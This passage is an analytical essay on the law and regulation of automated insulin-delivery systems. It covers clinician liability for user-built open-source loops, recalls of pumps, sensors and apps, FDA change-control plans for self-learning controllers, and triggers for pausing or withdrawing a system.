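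Doctors may sometimes have to raise the subject themselves. In its 2020 consent guidance, the GMC tells them to share information about reasonable alternatives, including treatments they think would help more than those they can offer. But staying silent is unlikely to be negligent, according to Dickson's *Do-It-Yourself Diabetes Technology and the Law*, which summarises a later paper by the same Birmingham group. In an earlier case about a vein treatment, an English judge held that a "reasonable alternative" must be both accepted practice and something a competent doctor would know about. A diabetes specialist should know about user-built loops by now, but building one is not yet accepted practice.

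A patient who already uses a self-built or altered system should get the same care as anyone else. The clinician can review the glucose data, check the settings against the patient's needs, and go over backup insulin and manual dosing as usual. A clinician who doesn't understand the algorithm should say so rather than guess, because a patient harmed by wrong advice could sue. Refusing further supplies could also be negligent. It may leave the patient without a working pump, and it encourages other patients to hide what they use.

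### Recommending a system or prescribing its parts

A doctor who recommends a user-built loop takes on more responsibility. Under the GMC's prescribing guidance, the doctor must be satisfied that there is enough evidence or experience of its safety and effectiveness, oversee the patient's care and record the reasons. The guidance allows doctors to prescribe an unlicensed medicine when a patient's medical needs require it, and the High Court held in a case about an eye drug that it allows other exceptions. Roberts and colleagues conclude that reducing the daily burden of diabetes could be a good enough reason.

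That conclusion is plausible, but NICE had already supported the eye drug, and no comparable body has endorsed user-built loops. An exception is also harder to justify now that many British patients can get an approved loop. Recommending a user-built loop seems defensible mainly when approved systems are unavailable or have failed the patient, and the patient can maintain the software.

Prescribing the sensor and pump is easier to justify, because each is an approved device. The doctor should check whether the manufacturer's instructions rule out using the device in a system that the patient builds or alters, since the UK device regulator warns that doctors and their employers may be liable for injuries from off-label use. The doctor should also confirm that their own insurance covers such use.

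The GMC replaced its core guidance, *Good medical practice*, in January 2024. The new edition still requires treatment based on the best available evidence and doesn't mention insulin loops, so the earlier analysis still largely applies. Professional bodies have become more supportive. Diabetes UK once advised clinicians to support users but not to raise the subject. Hejla and colleagues report that the American and European diabetes associations now recommend supporting patients who choose these systems. An international consensus statement in 2022 went further by calling the systems safe and effective, though several of its authors had helped to develop or study them.

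German clinicians have less freedom, according to a 2018 legal opinion that Oliver, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Open source automated insulin delivery*, summarise.

| What the clinician does | UK | German opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions user-built loops | Allowed, and GMC guidance may sometimes require it | No duty to do so |
| Treats a current user | Should continue normal care | Must warn about improper use and record the warning |
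| Recommends building one | Counts as prescribing, so needs evidence and recorded reasons | Should not encourage it |
| Trains users | No specific rule, but wrong advice could be negligent | May become the device's legal operator |
| Puts a patient in touch with an expert user | No specific rule | Could face prosecution |

According to the opinion, anyone who builds a system and passes it to another patient can also be prosecuted. A German clinic that copied the Vancouver clinic would therefore take a serious legal risk.

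### A pharmacist who refused insulin

In *Balancing continuity of care and liability concerns* (Elezzabi, 2025), a patient in Alberta describes waiting four years for a publicly funded pump. About a week after starting it, the patient took an insulin prescription to a pharmacist they had known since childhood and mentioned plans to use a home-built loop, which the patient's endocrinologist supported. The pharmacist cited liability, refused to fill the prescription, asked for a new one and told the diabetes clinic.

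The patient had no insulin left except what was in the pump. They got a new prescription from their family doctor, went back and said they would not be looping. They no longer tell pharmacists about the system. Elezzabi heard only the patient's side, so the pharmacist may have had reasons that the article leaves out.

It would have been reasonable for the pharmacist to ask whether the prescriber had agreed to this use. But a phone call would have settled that, and the patient urgently needed insulin whether or not they used a loop. A pharmacist in this position should dispense the insulin, record the concern and contact the prescriber the same day.

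### When parents build a loop for a child

Adults can accept a risk for themselves, but parents have to act in their child's interests. In *Legal and Ethical Issues Arising from the Use of Emerging Technologies*, Johnston and Gillam discuss a hypothetical five-year-old in Australia whose well-informed parents have connected his sensor and pump with open-source software. They conclude that the choice is within the parents' discretion, because others should overrule parents only if the child is likely to suffer significant harm. The doctor should explain the risks, record the discussion and keep treating the child.

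They contrast him with a ten-year-old whose glucose got worse after his parents bought an approved pump against medical advice and then hardly used its controls. The comparison gives good reason to judge how the family manages the device as well as whether a regulator has approved it.

English courts have also considered the evidence for the treatments parents choose. In 2014 a judge let the parents of Ashya King choose proton therapy for his brain tumour because it was a reasonable treatment. In an earlier case, a judge rejected a mother's choice of alternative medicine because she couldn't show that it worked. Given the results of CREATE, a user-built loop is closer to proton therapy than to alternative medicine, at least from the age of seven. There is less evidence for younger children, although Lum and colleagues included 67 of them. No court has decided whether parents may use such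 a system against medical advice.

School staff can't be expected to understand the algorithm, but they have to keep the child safe for several hours a day. The parents, school and diabetes team should agree on a written plan that covers:

- how to treat low glucose, and when to call an ambulance
- how to stop automatic dosing, and who gives insulin afterwards
- who gives the lunchtime dose, especially if a parent can send doses remotely
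- where the phone stays, since a phone ban or a PE lesson could disconnect the loop

Separated parents need the same plan in both homes. If only one of them understands the system, the other must at least be able to return the child to manual dosing. An older child should have a real say, and a teenager who doesn't want the system shouldn't have to wear it just because a parent enjoys improving it.

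### Who is liable when nobody sells the system?

Suppose a coding error makes an app lose its record of recent insulin, and the user has a seizure after a second dose. The user could try to sue the volunteers who wrote the code, but dozens of people in different countries may have changed it. The volunteers also warn that users build the app at their own risk. The EU's new product liability law excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. Dickson notes that UK law often treats software as a service, not a product.

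It is also unclear whether device regulation applies to the code. Roberts and colleagues thought that these systems fell outside it because the code was hosted on servers outside the EU. Dickson reports that the UK regulator considers uncompiled software to be covered if its authors supply all the installation instructions. On that view, volunteers who write better instructions could take on more legal duties, which would be a bad incentive.

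The pump's manufacturer would answer that it had warned against using the pump this way. The patient could reply that some manufacturers knowingly leave their pumps' communications open to such apps. Courts have not settled whether that makes a pump defective. Under ordinary negligence law, a clinician would be liable only for their own careless advice or treatment.

Courts might also find that users accepted the risk by going to so much trouble to build the system. That argument is reasonable for known problems such as lost connections, but weaker for a hidden error that no user could have found. It doesn't work against a child, who did not accept the risk. An injured user may well have nobody to claim compensation from, and clinicians who discuss these systems should tell patients this.

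### From volunteers' code to an approved product

Tidepool, a non-profit in California, turned Loop into a product that the FDA could review. Tidepool used the data Lum and colleagues collected from people who built their own systems. The FDA cleared Tidepool Loop in January 2023, the first time it had cleared an algorithm from the open-source movement.

Tidepool kept Loop's basic method of predicting glucose, but to meet the special controls for insulin controllers, it had to add things volunteers couldn't provide, such as a fixed version of the software, tests with ordinary users, training and a company to handle complaints. The old Medtronic pumps that made Loop possible would not have met the rules on secure connections.

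After clearance, Tidepool still needed a pump company as a partner before patients could get a working system. Sequel Med Tech began selling twiist, a pump that runs Tidepool's algorithm, in the United States in July 2025, about ten years after the first version of Loop.

Lal and colleagues see the clearance as support for the safety of open-source development. It shows that volunteers can produce a method good enough for a regulator. But the FDA reviewed one version with specified equipment, so its decision provides little evidence about a copy that someone has altered and connected to a different pump. Where twiist is available, a clinician can offer it to a patient who wants Loop, and the patient has a company to call when something goes wrong.

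## Monitoring, updating and withdrawing systems in use

A company that sells a dosing system has to keep checking it after release. Trials are too small to reveal a harm that affects one user in 5,000, and the software, sensors and phones in the system keep changing. Between 2024 and 2026 the FDA published notices about failures in nearly every part of an insulin loop.

### What to watch

The law relies mostly on reports of harm. In the US, a manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that its device may have caused, or about a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. EU manufacturers generally have 15 days to report a serious incident and 10 if someone died. Both systems depend on somebody noticing a problem and connecting it to the device, but dose logs can reveal problems that people have missed.

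In March 2026, Insulet recalled some Omnipod 5 pods, which are disposable insulin pumps that stick to the skin. A small tear in the internal tubing could let insulin leak inside the pod, and the FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* warns that the leak may not trigger an alarm. Insulet had reported 476 serious injuries and no deaths by 17 April. The log of a leaking pod should show the controller commanding more and more insulin while glucose stays high. One log like this might result from a meal the user forgot to enter, but 40 from the same production lot would suggest that the pods were faulty. Insulet can evidently link pods to lots, since it now messages users who activate a pod from an affected lot.

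Manufacturers should also track how often pumps stop or enter fallback mode. The software in Tandem's Mobi pump could wrongly detect a motor fault and stop the insulin, and MedTech Dive reports four serious injuries by 4 November 2025. Comparing the number of stops with the number of motors engineers found broken could expose such an error. For alerts, it helps to measure how long users take to respond at each hour of the day. If the usual response time at 3 a.m. doubles after a phone update, the alerts may have gone silent.

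A system's log can't record a seizure or a hospital stay, so clinics should ask about severe events at every visit and report them to the manufacturer. They should also ask patients who have stopped using the system, because the manufacturer no longer receives their data.

Averages can hide harm to a small group. Suppose 9,500 users have 15 episodes of severe low blood sugar per 100 patient-years, and 500 users on dialysis have 45. The overall rate is 16.5, only slightly above 15, although the rate among users on dialysis is three times that of the others. Manufacturers should therefore report results separately by age, type of diabetes, kidney disease and pregnancy, where each group has enough users.

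### Why a count of reports is not a rate

The FDA receives more than 2 million reports of device-related deaths, injuries and malfunctions a year, according to Healthcare Brew's *Recall Roundup* (2026). The number of reports about one product depends on three things:

reports = N × r × p

Here N is the number of patient-years of use, r is the true rate of the event and p is the share of events that people report. A regulator who knows only the number of reports can't work out r.

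Dexcom's *CGM App Version Pre-Obsolescence ACM*, a notice to users of its glucose-sensor app, reports 54,684 complaints potentially linked to one fault between October 2022 and May 2025. That is about 4 complaints per 100 patient-years if the app had an average of 500,000 users over those 32 months, or about 1 if it had 2 million. If only one in ten affected users complained, the true rate of the fault is ten times the complaint rate.

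The injury count and the device count must also cover the same people. In December 2025, HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* reported a fault affecting about 3 million sensors, with more than 700 serious injuries worldwide and about 60 in the US. That is about one reported injury per 4,300 sensors if the 3 million were spread across the world, or one per 50,000 if they were all in the US. Many of the sensors may also have been unused.

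Publicity also changes the proportion of injuries that get reported. Abbott's count of injuries from this fault had reached 860 by 7 January 2026, but some of the increase may have come from people who read about the recall and reported an earlier injury. Regulators could avoid much of this confusion by requiring manufacturers of connected systems to report patient-years with every injury count, which they can estimate from their own data.

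### Four failures in insulin loops

The sensor fault made some of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors read lower than the true glucose. NTD's *7 Deaths Potentially Linked to Faulty Glucose Sensors* (2025) reports that Abbott found the fault through internal testing. On 24 November 2025 the company told users to check their serial numbers, throw away affected sensors and request free replacements. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists seven deaths as well as the 860 injuries, but does not separate people on closed loops from those who dosed by hand. A person who sees a falsely low reading may skip insulin, and a controller would cut the dose automatically. A dose cap does not prevent this underdosing. In 2024 Abbott had recalled other Libre 3 sensors for falsely high readings. Cardiovascular Business' *Safety update* (2024) reports two injuries from that fault.

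The second failure began in a phone app that didn't calculate doses. Tandem released version 2.7 of its t:connect app for iPhones on 12 February 2024. The app could repeatedly crash and restart, which increased its radio traffic with the insulin pump and drained the pump's battery. A pump with a flat battery delivers no insulin. Reports of battery depletion revealed the problem, according to MD+DI's *Tandem’s Recalled Insulin Pump App Connected to 224 Injuries*. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* lists 85,863 affected devices, 224 injuries by 15 April and no deaths. Tandem told users in March to install version 2.7.1, but some pumps still lost power too fast, and the company released another correction on 20 August. Manufacturers should therefore keep measuring a fault after releasing a fix.

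A fault in the controller itself affected far fewer people. Version 7.9 of Tandem's pump software, used with the Control-IQ+ controller, could miscalculate the glucose trend after a gap in sensor data if the reading before or after the gap was above 255 mg/dL. The pump could then give too much or too little insulin. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) covers 63 pumps and lists a software design change as the cause. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) covers 85 pumps of another model. Neither record gives the number of injuries or explains how Tandem found the fault. Tandem phoned customers on 28 February 2025 and told them to turn off automatic control, which left the pump delivering insulin at their programmed background rate.

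In the fourth failure, the phone app stopped showing glucose when the transmitter on a Dexcom G7 or ONE+ sensor failed, but it didn't sound the "Sensor Failed" alert. This fault caused the 54,684 complaints. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Apps Correction* lists no injuries or deaths, and neither the FDA nor Dexcom explains how the company found the error. Dexcom notified users in July 2025 and blocked the old versions of the app after 20 August. Blocking stops people from using the faulty app, but anyone whose phone can't run the new one needs another way to receive readings.

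Alerts can also fail when the medical app works properly. In a February safety notice, the FDA (2025) described users who missed alerts because of a "do not disturb" setting, new wireless earphones or an incompatible phone update. The agency advises checking alert settings at least once a month. With monthly checks, an alert that breaks on a random day stays broken for about 15 days on average, so an app that tested its own sound every evening would be much safer. A separate receiver does not fully solve the problem. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Receiver Recall* reports at least 56 injuries linked to Dexcom receivers whose speakers could fail.

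Clinics should act on the manufacturer's letter without waiting for the FDA to classify the recall. The agency issued an early alert about the Libre sensors eight days after Abbott's letter, but took 72 days to place the recall in Class I, its most serious category.

### When a software change needs permission

For a cleared device, the manufacturer needs a new clearance before making a major change to the intended use, or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer first decides whether a change needs clearance, and must document that decision. A new method of estimating glucose during a data gap would probably need clearance, but a fix that only returns the software to its cleared specification usually doesn't. Devices with premarket approval need a supplement for changes that affect safety or effectiveness.

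Congress created another route in December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application, describing future changes, how it will test them, what results they must achieve and how they affect the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the manufacturer must follow the plan exactly, and a change that falls outside the plan or fails its tests needs a new submission.

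The current guidance for AI software is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), reissued that August. Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the FDA had already widened the guidance from machine learning to all AI-enabled software. For other devices, the agency published a draft, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024). It listed the final version for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, so a manufacturer should check which text applies before filing.

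In January 2026, the FDA cleared a version of Medtronic's SmartGuard insulin-dosing controller with a plan for connecting it to new pumps and sensors and retesting those already in use (FDA, 2026). A second clearance in February included a similar plan (FDA, 2026). The planned changes concern connected devices, and neither clearance summary mentions future changes to the dosing algorithm.

New sensors and pumps must meet their own special controls, but pairing them can still cause dosing errors. In August 2025 Tandem began recalling 122,958 pumps because a software defect could trigger an unexpected correction dose when the pump used a Dexcom G7 sensor, according to RegDataLab (2025). A plan for adding sensors should therefore require tests of the doses each new combination produces, as well as whether the devices exchange data correctly.

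A manufacturer can also limit the harm from a bad update by releasing it in stages. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA highlights new Class I recall for Dexcom CGM app* describes an update that Dexcom halted after just over 300 people had installed it. The Tandem phone app led to about one reported injury per 383 installations. If a first group of 300 users had the same risk, the chance of at least one report would be

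1 − (1 − 1/383)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.54

A first group of about 1,150 would raise that chance to 95%. But the company should measure battery life directly rather than wait for injuries, because a fall in battery life would show up in a much smaller group.

### Controllers that learn from the user

Medtronic describes SmartGuard as continually adapting to each person's insulin needs. The controller requires at least two days of insulin totals before it can start dosing automatically. It updates its figures for each person using a fixed method, so the FDA can review that method once. A controller that rewrote its own dosing rule from experience would be harder to regulate.

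The test for a new submission assumes that the company replaces one version with another and can compare the two. With a controller that learns at home, every user soon has a different version, and many small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose the controller assumes that one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 60 mg/dL, and may reduce this figure by 5% a week. After ten weeks in the same direction the figure is

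60 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 36 mg/dL

To lower glucose by 160 mg/dL, the controller would now calculate 4.5 units instead of 2.7. No single weekly change looks significant, but together the changes raise the dose by two-thirds.

A change control plan has a related problem. The company promises to test each change before using it, but no engineer is available to test a change that the controller makes overnight in a patient's home. The device would have to run the test itself, for example by replaying the past two weeks of readings and rejecting the new version if it calculated unsafe doses. It should also keep the last version that worked and stay within a fixed margin of the settings a clinician has confirmed. In the example, a 20% limit would stop the figure at 48 mg/dL.

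Hardware faults can cause a controller to learn the wrong dose. If an insulin pod leaks for two days, the controller may learn to deliver far more insulin than the user needs, causing an overdose when the next pod works properly. The controller should therefore stop learning when it detects a possible leak or sensor fault, and discard what it learned during that time.

The FDA's AI guidance allows plans for updates that happen automatically and differ between patients. A learning controller could therefore in principle have such a plan, although the SmartGuard plans are not a precedent for this. In the EU, a notified body must approve changes that could affect the safety or performance of a class III device. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to medical devices, manufacturers will be able to have some learned changes assessed in advance.

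### Security updates

Since 2023, US law has required manufacturers applying to sell connected devices to give the FDA a plan for finding, disclosing and fixing security weaknesses after release. They must also list each device's software components, so that they can tell whether a newly discovered weakness affects it. Medtronic assessed whether an attack on SmartGuard could expose or alter data, or stop the system working. A company that finds a serious weakness should tell users about the risk and what to do until a patch arrives, without giving details that would help an attacker.

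The FDA warns that a phone's security update may change alert settings, and advises users to turn off automatic updates until the device manufacturer has confirmed that the new version is compatible. Waiting protects the alerts but leaves the phone open to known attacks. Device manufacturers should test phone updates before their public release, so that users have to wait only a few days.

### Deciding in advance when to pause

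A company should agree with the regulator before launch on how much harm will trigger action, because it will be under pressure to keep selling if it waits for a crisis to decide. For common events, it can base the triggers on the expected number. If 10,000 users have 15 severe episodes of low blood sugar per 100 patient-years, the company should expect about 125 a month. Chance alone would rarely raise that to 160, so a month with 160 should start an investigation. A clinic with 40 users would expect one episode every two months, and three or more in a month would happen by chance only about once in 70 months.

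Some faults need no statistics. One confirmed case in which the software gave a dose that its own readings didn't justify is enough to act on, because the same code runs in every pump. Possible triggers for an insulin loop are:

| Finding | First response |
|---|---|
| Severe lows well above the expected number, overall or in one group | Tighten the dose cap for the people at risk and investigate |
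| A confirmed unjustified dose caused by software | Pause automatic dosing on that version, unless pausing would do more harm |
| Alerts that fail silently | Provide a second alarm, and pause overnight use for anyone without one |
| Leaking pumps or falsely low readings | Replace the parts and leave the dose cap alone |
| A dangerous fault that the company can't correct, or worse results than with available alternatives | Withdraw the system |

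The fourth response matters because tightening the cap seems cautious but would give even less insulin to people who already get too little.

Pausing a system can also harm patients. Suppose a loop prevents four severe lows per 100 patient-years compared with manual dosing, and a fault in one pump in 200 causes two extra severe lows a year in each affected user. Across all users, the fault causes one severe low per 100 patient-years. Turning off every loop would then cause four severe lows for each one it prevented, so the company should warn users and find the faulty pumps. If the fault affected one pump in 20, it would cause ten severe lows per 100 patient-years, and a general pause would be right.

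Pausing automatic dosing is easier in some settings than in others. Control-IQ+ users could go back to a programmed insulin rate, but iLet users might need injections or another pump because the iLet doesn't require a programmed rate. In an operating theatre the anaesthetist can take over at once, so a hospital can reasonably pause a system after a single unexplained dose. Whoever decides whether to pause a system should not be responsible for sales, and should decide in advance what evidence would allow automatic dosing to resume.

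### When a company ends support

A dosing system can become unsafe, even without a new fault, if its manufacturer stops supplying sensors, tubing or security patches. According to its *Control-IQ Technology* page, Tandem Diabetes Care offers software updates only to customers whose pumps are in warranty, and it may not develop future updates for every product. Its *Software Updates* page excludes some older pumps altogether. A company can reasonably charge for new features, but it should provide safety corrections free for as long as it knows that patients depend on the device.

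Johnson & Johnson announced in October 2017 that it would close Animas, its insulin pump business, which had about 90,000 users. It arranged for Medtronic to offer them replacement pumps and kept providing supplies until September 2019. Patients had almost two years to switch, but many had to learn a different system or find another supplier. A company that goes bankrupt may give only a few weeks' notice.

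Since January 2025, EU manufacturers have had to give at least six months' warning, except in exceptional circumstances, before they interrupt or end the supply of a device if this could seriously harm patients. Six months may be too short. A clinic that has 200 people on one system and can train five a week on another needs 40 weeks, or about nine months, to move them all.

Before a clinic adopts a system, it should ask the manufacturer to state in writing the minimum time it will support the system, and to provide a plan for what happens afterwards. Patients need to be able to export their settings and dose history, because a new clinic or pump will have to start from them. They also need enough sensors and tubing to last through the change, and a working manual method in case the replacement arrives late. If the company can no longer fix security weaknesses, it should tell users whether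 they can safely turn off the radio link and keep using the pump by hand.
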